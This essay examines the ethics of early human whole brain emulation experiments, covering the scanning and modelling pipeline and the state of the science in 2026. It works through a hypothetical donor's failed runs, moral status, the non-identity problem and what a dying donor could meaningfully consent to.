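# Wronging People in Early Whole Brain Emulation Experiments: Uninformed Participants and Whether Experience Would Reduce the Risk

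## What an early human brain emulation experiment would involve

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technique for scanning a particular brain in great detail, building a software model that works the way that brain worked, and running the model on a computer. The running model, and the person it may amount to, is called the emulation. The person whose brain is scanned is the donor. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a technical roadmap for the idea in 2008. Nobody has emulated a human brain or fully emulated a fly's brain, although a company said in March 2026 that it had done the latter.

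If whole brain emulation is ever tried on people, the first attempts will be experiments on them. Researchers usually tell participants what will happen and ask them to agree. An early donor would have to agree without knowing what being an emulation is like or how often emulations go wrong, because nobody would know yet. The emulation could not agree beforehand, because there would be nobody to ask until researchers started it. Whether practice would help depends partly on what would go wrong in the first experiments, and so on how those experiments would work.

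*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) is the fullest recent survey of the method, though it deliberately leaves out ethics and consciousness. It distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as the original by any means, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make one up, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

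### From a living brain to a running model

Researchers first record the donor's brain activity while the donor is alive, because a map of a dead brain shows which neurons connect but not how they behave. In larval zebrafish, which are transparent, researchers can film tens of thousands of neurons at once, but they can't do this in people. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that human recordings at this level of detail come only from clinical settings and tiny volumes of tissue. Methods that cover a whole living human brain, such as functional MRI, cannot pick out a single neuron.

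The next step is to preserve the brain, and there is very little time to do it. In *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, the founder of Nectome, a brain preservation company, says the aim is a "traceable" brain, in which a microscopist can follow every synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another) back to the neurons it joins. In rat experiments, the limit was about twelve minutes without blood flow. Nectome has preserved a pig's brain after death within that limit, with results that look traceable. The best-preserved whole human brain the founder knows of is not traceable. It came from a 46-year-old man whose body the company reached about ninety minutes after he died.

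The twelve-minute window rules out waiting for a natural death, so Nectome plans to work with terminally ill clients who use legal medical aid in dying. The client swallows the medication, and the team may begin only after the client is declared dead. The company's earlier technique had to start before death, which is why MIT Technology Review titled its 2018 article *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal*.

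The scan destroys the brain. Technicians cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a complete wiring diagram of the brain. A newer method, expansion microscopy, also requires dead tissue. It swells the tissue with a polymer until ordinary light microscopes can resolve the fine detail, and it lets researchers dye particular proteins.

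A non-destructive scan would leave the donor alive while an emulation ran alongside. No existing instrument comes close to the resolution such a scan would need. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes the nearest thing so far, a 2024 simulation at Fudan University. The researchers simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain, although the scan was far too coarse to show individual cells. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of natural speed, which took about ten hours of computing. It was a test of hardware, and nobody supposes that it produced a conscious copy of the person scanned.

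After the scan, the team has to turn the brain's wiring diagram, or connectome, into a running simulation. They model each neuron as an equation with adjustable numbers, such as how strongly each synapse acts on it and how quickly it recovers after firing. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not the exact strength of each synapse, its delay or the electrical properties of the cell. Where recordings exist, modellers adjust the numbers until the model fires as the living neurons did. For a human donor, they would mostly have to infer these numbers from anatomy and chemistry, using rules worked out in small animals where researchers can measure both structure and activity.

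A brain also needs a body and an environment. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes one way to provide them. When something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, the matching sensory neurons in the brain model are activated. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds. Software reads the activity of a few output neurons and converts it into commands such as "turn" or "groom". The body moves, which changes what the fly senses next, and the cycle repeats. A human emulation would need sight, sound and signals from inside the body, including hormones. The bodily signals are hard to leave out. A map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026, suggests that behaviour arises from many local circuits between nerves and body, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior,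 new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

The team starts the model only after this work is done. A run is one period of operation from a given starting state. The team compares the results of each run with what it knows about the donor, looks for the cause of any mismatch, changes the model and runs it again.

### Why the first runs would probably fail

The method involves repeated attempts because nobody knows in advance which biological details matter. Glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), direct electrical links between neurons and the chemicals that alter how whole circuits behave may all be essential, or some may be dispensable. Zanichelli and colleagues think this can only be settled by going back and forth between model and experiment. They call emulation "the integrative test of the entire pipeline" because running one reveals mismatches that show where the data or the model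 falls short, which helps researchers decide what to measure next.

Lifelike behaviour on screen is weak evidence that an emulation's faults have been fixed. When Eon's chief executive announced "We've uploaded a fruit fly", the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* replied that the virtual body already had controllers for walking and grooming, so a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would have made much the same video. Two weeks after the announcement, another group had used a neural network based on a worm's connectome to steer a virtual fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the real test is whether the model's internal activity matches the animal's, and whether an "upload" carries one individual's memories.

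With flies, researchers can meet that standard slowly, by examining more flies. With a single human donor, a destructive scan would leave them no second brain to slice and no living donor to question. They could compare the emulation only with recordings made beforehand and the recollections of people who knew the donor, so much of the checking would have to consist of watching the emulation and talking to it. If the emulation is a person, that person would be the main source of evidence about what had gone wrong.

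Two readers commenting under the essay on Eon's fly disagree about how badly an imperfect brain model would fail. One expects brains to tolerate error well, since artificial neural networks keep working after engineers prune them or add noise. The other answers that random noise is easier to tolerate than a systematic error. An ordinary dose of LSD puts perhaps a microgram in the brain, but it changes a person's whole state of mind because it disturbs signalling everywhere in a similar way. A modeller who got one signalling pathway wrong would cause the same kind of disturbance. The first reader replies that tests on small clusters of neurons should catch such a large error before anyone builds a whole brain. That is fair, but those tests would not catch errors that appear only at full scale.

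Systematic faults in an emulation matter more ethically than random gaps. A model with random gaps might produce only noise, but one with a systematic fault in, say, the chemistry of arousal might run smoothly and leave someone confused or terrified. Such an emulation works well enough that a person may be there, but with damage or distress that the donor never had.

### The state of the science in late 2026

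The table draws on Zanichelli and colleagues and on Schons, with newer fly figures from *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026).

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Simulation so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Complete, from about ten animals | Brain and body together, basic behaviours only |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain; over 166,000 with the nerve cord | Complete for both sexes | Whole brain with simplified neurons; feeding and grooming |
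| Larval zebrafish | under a million | Images of the whole brain; corrections to the tracing unfinished | Mostly single circuits, such as eye control |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, corrections unfinished | Individual brain regions |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully corrected | Full number of neurons, wiring mostly guessed |

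In September 2026, Google and the Janelia research campus released the connectome of a male fly's central nervous system, the largest complete connectome to date by number of neurons. Within days, people had connected it to video games, and some said they worried that someone was torturing a virtual fly. Mineault responded that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains are not conscious. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement through the connectome.

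Eon's account of its fly is much more modest than the announcement. The model treats neurons as simple switches with a threshold and largely leaves out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. The team chose many of the links between brain and body by hand, and used only a few output neurons, where a real fly has more than a thousand. The company described the visual system activity shown to viewers as somewhat "decorative".

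Researchers have since built "digital twins" from the mapped cubic millimetre of mouse brain and the activity recorded in it, according to Princeton University (2025). That cube is about 0.2% of a mouse brain.

Nearly everything needed to emulate a human brain is missing. The only human sample mapped so far is less than a millionth of a brain, and images of a whole one would fill more than two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. Schons calculates that mapping a human connectome for a billion dollars would require cutting the cost to one cent per neuron, from roughly $100 in recent work on small animals. He estimates that even with the crudest model neurons, a human-scale run would take about 20,000 graphics processors, which would spend most of their time waiting for data. He considers the shortage of recordings more serious than all of this, and no one has a recording method that would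 work on a whole mammalian brain.

Schons guesses that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but he adds that it could easily be 20 to 50 years later. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts it a few decades away. A good emulation of a fly or a larval zebrafish might take three to eight years. AI has enormously sped up neuron tracing, but Schons doubts it can do the same for steps that depend on chemistry and living tissue.

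He also expects the first human emulations to be generic, built from the data of many brains and not meant to be anyone in particular. None of the donors would have reason to expect to wake up as the emulation, though it might still be conscious when it ran. Reproducing a particular person, including their memories, is a further, more speculative step. Consent becomes most complicated at that step, because the donor can hope to survive as the emulation.

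### Ana

Suppose researchers have overcome all these obstacles and are ready to emulate a hypothetical person, Ana, who is dying and agrees to a destructive scan. The team records what it can of her brain in her last weeks, preserves it within minutes of her death, then slices and images it. Much later, they have a model of her brain, with a simulated body in a simulated room. It runs at normal speed, so an hour for the team is an hour for anyone inside. Each run starts from the same scan, so whoever wakes in it should have Ana's memories up to about the time of her death and none from earlier runs.

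In run 1, the body twitches, the voice produces scraps of words, and the model's activity never comes to resemble the recordings from Ana. The team stops the run after an hour. They cannot tell whether the emulation was conscious. They then correct what they believe is the fault.

In run 2, the emulation is lucid. It answers to Ana's name and recognises people she knew, but it is in distress and can say only that something is wrong. The team pauses the run and saves its state. After more corrections, they start run 3, which is stable. The emulation talks calmly, remembers what Ana remembered, and continues to run.

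Succeeding after only two failures would be a remarkably good engineering result, but the experiment may have wronged two people. Ana, the donor, agreed to something that nobody could properly describe to her, and nobody asked the emulation for its consent before starting any of the three runs.

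## Harming, wronging, and who is there to be wronged

Harming someone means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, or putting them in a bad state. Wronging someone means failing in a duty owed to them, which gives them grounds for complaint. A drunk driver who breaks a pedestrian's leg does both, but a person can do either without the other.

Suppose a researcher tests a new brain scanner on a sleeping hospital patient without asking him. The scan is painless and has no after-effects. The researcher deletes the images, and the patient never finds out. He is no worse off, but the researcher has wronged him, because it was up to him whether to take part. Now suppose a surgeon tells a patient that an ear operation carries a one-in-fifty risk of deafness. The patient understands this and agrees. The surgeon operates carefully, but the patient still loses her hearing. The operation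 has harmed her, but the surgeon has not wronged her.

### Ana's three runs

In run 1, the model of Ana's brain twitched and produced scraps of words for an hour before the team stopped it. If nobody was there to experience that hour, the run cannot have harmed or wronged the emulation. If somebody was, an hour of dim, neutral sensation would do no harm, though the emulation might still have been wronged, as the sleeping patient was. An hour of terror would harm the emulation even if nobody outside could detect it.

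Run 2 seems to have harmed the emulation, since it was lucid and in distress. It is less clear whether the team also wronged it. When an operation goes badly, the surgeon can point to the patient's consent. The team never got the emulation's consent, and it is doubtful that Ana could consent on its behalf.

The emulation in run 3 is calm and goes on living, so it is hard to say what harm the team has done. Its complaint, if it has one, is that somebody made a major decision about it without asking. The sleeping patient is an imperfect comparison, because the researcher could have woken him and asked. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) adds that the emulation depends entirely on whoever controls the computer, who can edit or erase it. Adults often depend on others for their lives, for example when they board a plane, but they usually choose to, whereas an emulation cannot choose whether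 to be created.

Chomanski doesn't conclude that creating an emulation is always wrong. He imagines a genie who offers a man called Balthasar the chance to let a frozen embryo grow into a child with good prospects. But Balthasar will control a device in the child's body that can change the child's personality or kill the child at the press of a button. Chomanski thinks it would be permissible for Balthasar to accept in a world where everyone reliably acts justly, but not in a world of sadists. The child is equally dependent in both worlds, so the permissibility depends on whether anyone is likely to abuse the power. If that is right, run 3 does not wrong the emulation just by putting it at the team's mercy, provided something reliable stops the team from mistreating it.

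Ana, the donor, could have complaints of her own about all three runs, for example if the team played down the risks when she agreed.

### Could an emulation have moral status?

The emulation can have a complaint only if it has moral status, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake. Bostrom (2018) illustrates this with two examples in *The Interests of Digital Minds*. Kicking over a little pyramid of pebbles may wrong the person who stacked it, but cannot wrong the pyramid. Kicking a dog with its owner's permission does not wrong the owner, but is still wrong because it harms the dog. If Ana's emulation is like the pebbles, only Ana and the people who care about her can have a complaint. If it is more like the dog, or like Ana, someone else's permission may not be enough.

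The usual argument that an emulation would have moral status goes like this:

1. A good enough emulation has the same functional organisation as the donor's brain, meaning that its parts affect one another in the same pattern.
2. Functional organisation determines whether a system is conscious, and what it feels and wants. The material makes no difference.
3. So a good enough emulation would be conscious, and could suffer and want things as the donor could.
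4. Anything that can suffer and want things as a person can has the moral status of a person, whatever its material and origin.
5. So a good enough emulation has the moral status of a person.

The claim that organisation determines consciousness is a form of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays. Pain, for instance, is the state that an injury typically causes and that makes a person try to get away from its source. On this view, a silicon system could be in pain if one of its states played the same role. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) accept this and think that sufficiently accurate human emulations would be conscious, though they offer all their propositions "very tentatively".

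They cite the philosopher David Chalmers for support. In his best-known argument on the subject, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that send the same signals the neurons would have sent, so her behaviour never changes. If silicon could not support consciousness, her experience would have to fade or vanish along the way while she sincerely insisted that she felt the same as ever. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. A critic can answer that it would be strange but not impossible.

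One of Mandelbaum's (2022) two main objections in *Everything and More* is that a wiring diagram leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that affect every neuron and synapse even in the roundworm. Drugs can put people to sleep or make them calm, excited or delusional, probably without altering any wiring. An emulation built from wiring alone might therefore lack moods and motivation. Mandelbaum thinks wanting something partly consists in feeling a certain way, so such an emulation might want nothing. Many philosophers also hold that a creature with no desires cannot have beliefs. An emulation with neither would be a "giant calculator" that nobody knew how to control.

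Supporters of emulation can reply that the model should include the chemistry too. Mandelbaum calls this position subneural functionalism, the view that function still determines the mind but some of the functions that matter are below the level of whole neurons. He considers it perhaps the best reply open to functionalists, but thinks it removes much of emulation's appeal, which was largely that it seemed to let researchers copy a brain without understanding all of it. If they had to copy every molecule, the project would be hopeless for the foreseeable future.

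This objection works well against emulations made from wiring alone, but researchers already expect that they may need more than wiring. It doesn't show that a more complete emulation would lack a mind. It may be reassuring about the crudest early attempts, because a model that leaves out the brain chemistry behind mood might be unable to suffer, but a team that had modelled some of that chemistry and got it wrong could not assume this about its own model.

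Mandelbaum also objects that function may not be enough for consciousness, however finely the team models it. He compares three theories. On the global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when it is available to many other processes, such as speech, reasoning and movement. On the higher-order thought theory, it is conscious when the person has a thought about it. A computer could meet either condition. On the biological theory, which the philosopher Ned Block defends, consciousness depends on the brain's biological mechanisms, including how it converts signals between electrical and chemical form. If so, a perfect emulation on ordinary computer hardware would feel nothing.

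Block bases one of his arguments on an experiment in which people briefly saw three rows of four letters. If a cue picked out a row after the letters had disappeared, people could report three or four letters from that row, whichever it was. Without a cue, they could report only three or four letters in total. Block concludes that they consciously saw all twelve letters but could not report most of them, so being conscious of something cannot just mean having it available to report. A functionalist can reply that all twelve letters were available, though not all at once, since people could report most of any row when asked.

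Block also argues that functionalists cannot explain why a functional state should feel like anything. Mandelbaum doubts that this helps the biological theory, which seems to have the same problem. He claims only that the biological theory is one of the few serious theories available, not that it is true. Chomanski leaves the dispute open and assumes that emulation has a high enough chance of working to deserve serious ethical thought. That seems right, because a team about to start run 1 would need to know what to do while philosophers still disagreed.

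Asking an emulation whether it feels conscious would not settle the question either. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that asking would start to yield "philosophically relevant information". But a faithful emulation of Ana would say it was conscious whether or not it felt anything, because it reproduces the processes that would have led her to say so. Gidney argues in *The Moral Status of Whole Brain Emulations*, a University of Sydney honours thesis, that no empirical test can determine whether an emulation is conscious, which leaves emulations as "moral question marks".

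A conscious emulation might still lack full moral status. If it had only bare awareness, with no pleasure, pain or desire, it might not matter for its own sake. But if it shared Ana's feelings and desires, anyone who gave it a lower moral status than hers would have to name a relevant difference between them. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that only psychological and social differences could matter directly, so being made of silicon would not count by itself. Bostrom and Shulman likewise propose that two beings with the same functions and the same experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist.

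They mention some possible exceptions, but these would probably support giving a human emulation a higher status. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren thinks that relationships can raise a being's status, and Ana's family might love her emulation. Shelly Kagan thinks that a severely disabled human has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, partly because the human could have had typical human abilities if events had gone slightly differently. That reason also applies to a flawed emulation that was one correction away from working properly.

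### Acting without knowing

To deal with this uncertainty, Sandberg proposes a "principle of analogy" for virtual animals in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). In a passage quoted in MercatorNet's *What if software could suffer?*, he recommends assuming that any emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treating it accordingly. On this principle, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail. He told Live Science that people should also give human emulations the benefit of the doubt about whether they feel and whether they deserve rights.

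MercatorNet's editor, Michael Cook, thinks this reduces animal rights to absurdity, since respect for anything that can suffer would lead to enforceable rights for software. But that conclusion is absurd only if software cannot suffer, and Cook gives no argument for that beyond betting that these dilemmas will never arise.

The likeness principle is easy to apply to run 3, because the emulation behaves like Ana. Run 1 is harder because the model's activity never came to resemble the recordings of Ana's brain, so it is unclear why the model should have her mental properties. Under Sandberg's rule, the team should still treat the model as a human being who may be badly brain-damaged.

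Philosophers have faced a similar problem with brain organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue grown from stem cells. *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness* (Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues, 2022) proposes a precautionary principle. Researchers should assume that something is conscious if experts disagree about whether it is and treating it as unconscious would do it more harm than good. They should then consider what kinds of experience it might have, based on its structure, its activity and the stimuli it responds to. For example, an organoid that responds to light might have flashes of visual experience, and one that resembled the brain's emotional circuits might have primitive emotions. These possible experiences determine how much moral consideration the organoid deserves.

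Under this approach, the team would check which parts of the model were working in run 1. If the circuits involved in pain and fear were active in roughly the normal way, the team would have reason to stop at once. If only some circuits for movement were working, it would have less reason to worry. This seems a better way to judge a badly broken emulation than its likeness to Ana, but it relies on knowing which activity goes with which experience, and that knowledge comes from healthy biological brains. For run 2, both approaches imply that a lucid emulation that says something is wrong deserves the same concern as a distressed human.

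It is uncertain whether organoids and emulations are conscious, for nearly opposite reasons. An organoid is made of the same material as a brain but has very little of its organisation, and it cannot speak or act. An emulation reproduces the organisation and behaviour in a different material. A biological theorist may therefore worry more about organoids, and a global workspace theorist more about emulations. Under integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical causal structure, even present-day organoids may be conscious. The theory's leading proponents deny that an ordinary computer could be conscious, whatever software it ran.

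If emulations are not conscious, Sandberg's rule could waste a great deal. He foresees large numbers of emulation "patients" that use up resources with no realistic prospect of a cure. Niikawa and colleagues allow researchers to drop the assumption of consciousness if it burdens others too much, for instance by blocking research that sick people need. The more theories imply that an emulation is conscious, the harder it is to justify dropping the assumption. A working human emulation would meet the criteria of at least two of the main theories of consciousness, so a team would need a very good reason to treat it as a mere program.

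None of the runs would wrong an emulation that had no conscious experience, but the team could still have been reckless. Bostrom imagines two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and are about to release the gas when one hears what might be knocking. The other says that since they can't be sure, they should start. Starting would be reckless even if the noise turned out to be the wind. If Ana agreed to the scan because she hoped to wake up, she would also have lost something.

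### A complaint about existing at all

Suppose that the emulation in run 2 was a person, and for the moment that it was somebody new and not Ana. The team later resumes the run, and the emulation lives for years. It is often confused and afraid, but it has friends and work it enjoys, and overall its life is worth living. It complains that the team should have waited until the model was ready. The team replies that waiting would not have given it a better life, because it would never have existed and somebody else would have lived instead.

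This is the non-identity problem, which arises when an emulation has serious faults but a life still worth living. It would not arise if the emulation's whole existence had been a few hours of distress, because a life can be bad enough to be worse than none.

Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983) gives the classic example. A fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child now, and gives him a poor start in life. People tell her it would be better for her child if she waited. But a child conceived years later would come from a different egg and sperm, and so would be a different person. As long as her son's life is worth living, her decision is not worse for him, yet it still seems that she should have waited.

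The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes three conflicting intuitions: an act can be wrong only if it is bad for some person, giving someone a flawed life that is still worth having is not bad for that person, and some acts of this kind seem plainly wrong. Most philosophers have concluded that at least one of these intuitions is false, and they most often reject the first.

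Parfit rejects it too. He compares the girl with another fourteen-year-old who will soon become sterile, so she must have a child now or never. Her child gets the same poor start, but she seems to have done nothing wrong. The difference is that the girl who could have waited might have had a child with a better life. Parfit suggests that if the same number of people will live either way, it is bad if those who live are worse off than the people who might have lived instead.

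Under his principle, the team would act wrongly if it started run 2 when it could have got the model right first, but the emulation would have no complaint. The team would have wronged nobody in particular, so it would have nobody to apologise to or compensate. The principle applies less neatly if the team could only find the fault by running the emulation. In that case, the team could not simply have made a sound emulation instead of the flawed one, because it might never have made a sound one without running the flawed one first.

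Others think that the emulation does have a complaint. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, a lecture handout on Shiffrin's 1999 article, gives the example of Jimmy, who has a painful and untreatable condition that he could not have been born without. If harm always means making someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, his parents cannot have harmed him by having him. Shiffrin thinks harm depends on the state someone ends up in, not on a comparison with some other life. She counts pain and disability as harms because they cut people off from the lives they want to live.

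She adds that the purpose of the harm matters. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to save his life. But if a rich man flies over an island dropping cubes of gold as presents, and one breaks somebody's arm, the victim has a complaint even if he is glad of the gold and better off overall, because nobody asked him whether he would accept the risk. Harming people without their consent is much harder to justify when the aim is to give them an extra benefit than when it is to save them from something worse. Someone who does not yet exist does not need saving from anything, so creating a person always means imposing some harm to provide a benefit that nobody could have missed.

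The same reasoning applies to ordinary parents. Shiffrin accepts this and concludes that having children is morally riskier than most people think, though not always wrong. Anyone who rejects even that conclusion will hesitate to use her argument against emulation. But the emulation in run 2 has a more serious complaint than most children do, because its harms were worse and the team had good reason to expect harms of that kind.

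Parfit's examples show that making someone better off is not always a defence. In one, a drunk driver hits a man, who loses a leg and so isn't called up for a war that would have killed him. The driver is still to blame. Parfit thinks this doesn't solve the non-identity problem, because the driver could not have known about the war, whereas people who create someone may know that that person would otherwise never exist.

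Rights offer a way around this. In an example from James Woodward, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because he is black, and the plane crashes. The refusal saved his life, but the airline violated his rights. It would have violated them even if it had known the plane would crash, provided it still refused him because of his race. If people can wrong someone without making him worse off, the emulation's complaint doesn't have to depend on comparing its life with never existing.

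One objection is that the airline could have respected the man's right by selling him the ticket, but nobody could have given this particular emulation a sound start. *Wrongful Life* (2004), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, answers that knowingly and avoidably putting a person in a position where she cannot enjoy a right violates that right, even if she is put there by being brought into existence. Similarly, someone who makes a promise knowing that it cannot be kept should not have made it.

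It is less clear which right the team would violate. A right to be asked before coming into existence would imply that parents wrong their children by having them, since nobody asks children either. A right not to be an unwilling research subject is more plausible. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, quoted in io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, compares creating the first conscious machines with engineering infants to have mental deficits so that scientists can study them. He expects any ethics committee to refuse. The proposal is appalling even though those infants would not otherwise have existed and some might have lives worth living. It also differs from ordinary parenthood, because parents do not usually conceive a child to find out what is wrong with it.

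The emulation might be glad to be alive and forgive the team, but forgiveness implies that the team wronged it, and the team could not have counted on being forgiven when it started the run. Bostrom and Shulman also warn against creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of being created, partly because someone could design them to approve.

All of this assumes the emulation is somebody new. If it is Ana, the non-identity problem disappears. Bostrom and Shulman think an emulation can be a way of surviving, like waking up after a coma. Ana existed long before run 2, and the team already had her scan. If the team had waited for the better model, she would have woken up calm. Starting too early made her worse off, and she has the same complaint as a patient whose doctors wake her from a coma too soon. If waiting would have meant never waking at all, she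 may be better off for the run, but that is a familiar kind of medical decision about someone who already exists.

If the emulation is not Ana, the problem returns, though emulations differ from the children in Parfit's example. A child conceived later is a different person because it comes from different cells, whereas runs 2 and 3 came from the same scan. If the same scan always produces the same new person, the person in run 2 could have had the better start that run 3 provided. If each run produces a different person, waiting would have replaced the emulation in run 2 with somebody else, so its complaint about being started has to rest on something like Shiffrin's view of harm or on rights.

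The non-identity problem does not excuse what the team does after starting the run. If the team can relieve the emulation's distress and chooses not to, it makes an existing person worse off.

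## What the donor would need to know, and what nobody could say

If Ana herself has a complaint, it is about the weeks before her death, when the team explained the experiment and she agreed to it. In research ethics, her signed agreement counts as informed consent only if the team told her what mattered to the decision, she understood it, nobody pressured or tricked her, and she was competent to decide.

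These requirements go back to 1947, when judges at Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors of experimenting on prisoners and set out ten rules for research, the Nuremberg Code. The first rule makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential", and the ninth lets participants end the experiment. The Belmont Report, which a US government commission published in 1979, groups the requirements under information, comprehension and voluntariness. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki extends similar principles to research on identifiable human material and data. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) write that the declaration would cover the donor, and arguably the emulation too, since it would be identifiable human data. But treating the emulation as Ana's data would protect only Ana and give the emulation no right to refuse anything.

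Some of the requirements would be hard for a dying donor to meet. Feygin and her co-authors want volunteers to train for a long time, like the year of instruction NASA gave its early astronauts, so that they can come to terms with the decision or back out. Ana may not have a year. Feygin and her co-authors would also exclude the research staff and their families to avoid pressure, much as the Human Genome Project barred its laboratory staff from giving DNA.

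Competence is a problem for people with dementia, who may want a scan before the disease destroys their memories. Medical aid in dying recently became legal in New York and Illinois, but Gilbert (2026) points out in *Four End-of-Life Options to Avoid Living with Advanced Dementia* that people hoping to avoid late-stage dementia don't qualify. US laws require patients to be close to death and still able to decide, and most people with dementia lose that ability long before they are close to death. A preservation company that relied on these laws would have to turn them away while they could still consent.

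### Three ways of being uninformed

Researchers sometimes withhold what they know. Suppose Ana's team had already emulated several monkeys, and some of the models showed brain activity typical of severe pain. If the team hid this for fear she would change her mind, it deceived her, and her agreement did not cover that risk. A team can also mislead a donor without hiding anything, if it announces its work in much bolder terms than it uses in its technical accounts, as Eon did.

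Sometimes nobody knows what the donor would need to be told. The team cannot tell Ana whether a failed run would hurt, because no one has ever been through one. This does not wrong her if the team admits that it doesn't know and could not easily have found out. But if a week's work on the monkey data would have answered the question and the team didn't do it, the team is at fault even though it hid nothing.

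Sometimes nobody asks for consent. The team may have published every fact it has by the time the emulation wakes in run 1, but the emulation never had a chance to refuse. The same can happen to a donor. Someone who left her brain to a laboratory for Alzheimer's research has not agreed to an emulation, however well the laboratory explained that research.

Honesty prevents the withholding of facts, and research can reduce ignorance, but neither gives a say to someone whom nobody asks.

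### An honest consent form

If the team told Ana everything it knew, her form might read like this:

1. We will record your brain activity while you are alive. After a doctor declares you dead, we will preserve your brain, slice it and photograph the slices. This will destroy it.
2. We will build a model of your brain and run it on a computer. We have done this with ____ animals, and the model's activity matched the animal's in ____ of them.
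3. Nobody has done this with a human being. The chance that it will work is ____.
4. We expect some runs to fail. For anyone who is conscious during a failed run, it will feel like ____.
5. If a run succeeds, the emulation will remember your life and will probably believe that it is you. The chance that you will have survived is ____.
6. You may withdraw at any time before you die. After that, the person who can stop the experiment is ____, and the emulation may leave it if ____.
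7. We will earn ____ if you take part.

The team can fill in the animal results and the money from its own records. It can complete item 6 by making a decision, so leaving that item blank would withhold something it could have told the donor. Feygin and her co-authors ask whether a donor could take back her uploaded mind once it was running as a separate individual, and they worry that a donor might regret the upload when ethical rules forbid turning the emulation off. They want researchers to settle such questions before choosing a donor.

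The chance of success is harder to state. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026) surveyed 334 US doctors, whose median estimate was a 25.5% chance that preservation under ideal conditions could keep enough information for a future revival. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues asked a different question of 22 people who work in preservation. On average, they gave a 62% chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that people in the field are probably more optimistic than other scientists.

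Neither number belongs on the form, because both are opinions about a technology that doesn't exist. Ana's survival also depends on five conditions: the preservation keeps the information, the scan captures it, the model works, the emulation is conscious, and the emulation is her. If each condition had a 70% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were met, the chance of all five would be about 17%. The 70% is made up, and nobody has measured the real figure for any of them.

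For item 4, the team could only list possibilities, such as nothing at all, confusion, or pain that the emulation cannot report. Before Ana signs, she should read Sandberg's statement, from a conference that io9 covered, that emulations might have "existences not worth experiencing" or be unable to express their wishes.

Item 5 might stay blank even after a thousand successful runs, because people who agree on all the facts about an emulation still disagree about whether the donor has survived. McKenzie and colleagues cite a survey that asked philosophers about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. About 40% thought this would be death and 35% survival. Of the 22 practitioners, 73% at least leaned towards the view that an ideal emulation would genuinely revive them, and 23% leaned the other way.

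*Would You Survive Brain Twinning?*, a post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute, considers a patient with an untreatable illness who is uploaded through electrodes placed between the two halves of his brain. It answers "Yes, and also no" to whether he survives, and suggests asking instead whether what matters to him would continue. The team could put that question to Ana. If she wants someone with her memories to comfort her daughter, a stable emulation might give her that whether or not she survives. If she wants to go on experiencing things herself, the team has to tell her that it does not know whether she will.

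### Agreeing to a risk nobody can measure

A consent form can still have value when some of the information is missing. Regulators accept consent from the first person to take a new drug, although nobody can give that person reliable odds. In 2006, six healthy men in London took an antibody called TGN1412 at about one five-hundredth of a dose that had seemed safe in animals. All six suffered organ failure and needed intensive care. The animal results were a poor guide to the risk in humans.

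People can consent to such trials because they can understand that the odds are unknown, and because researchers limit the danger. They test the drug on animals first, start with a tiny dose and raise it gradually. Since the London trial, the usual advice has been to give a new drug of this kind to one person and wait before giving it to the next. Participants can leave the trial, and doctors can treat them if something goes wrong. A volunteer who accepts the unknown risk is also relying on these precautions, which she can ask about.

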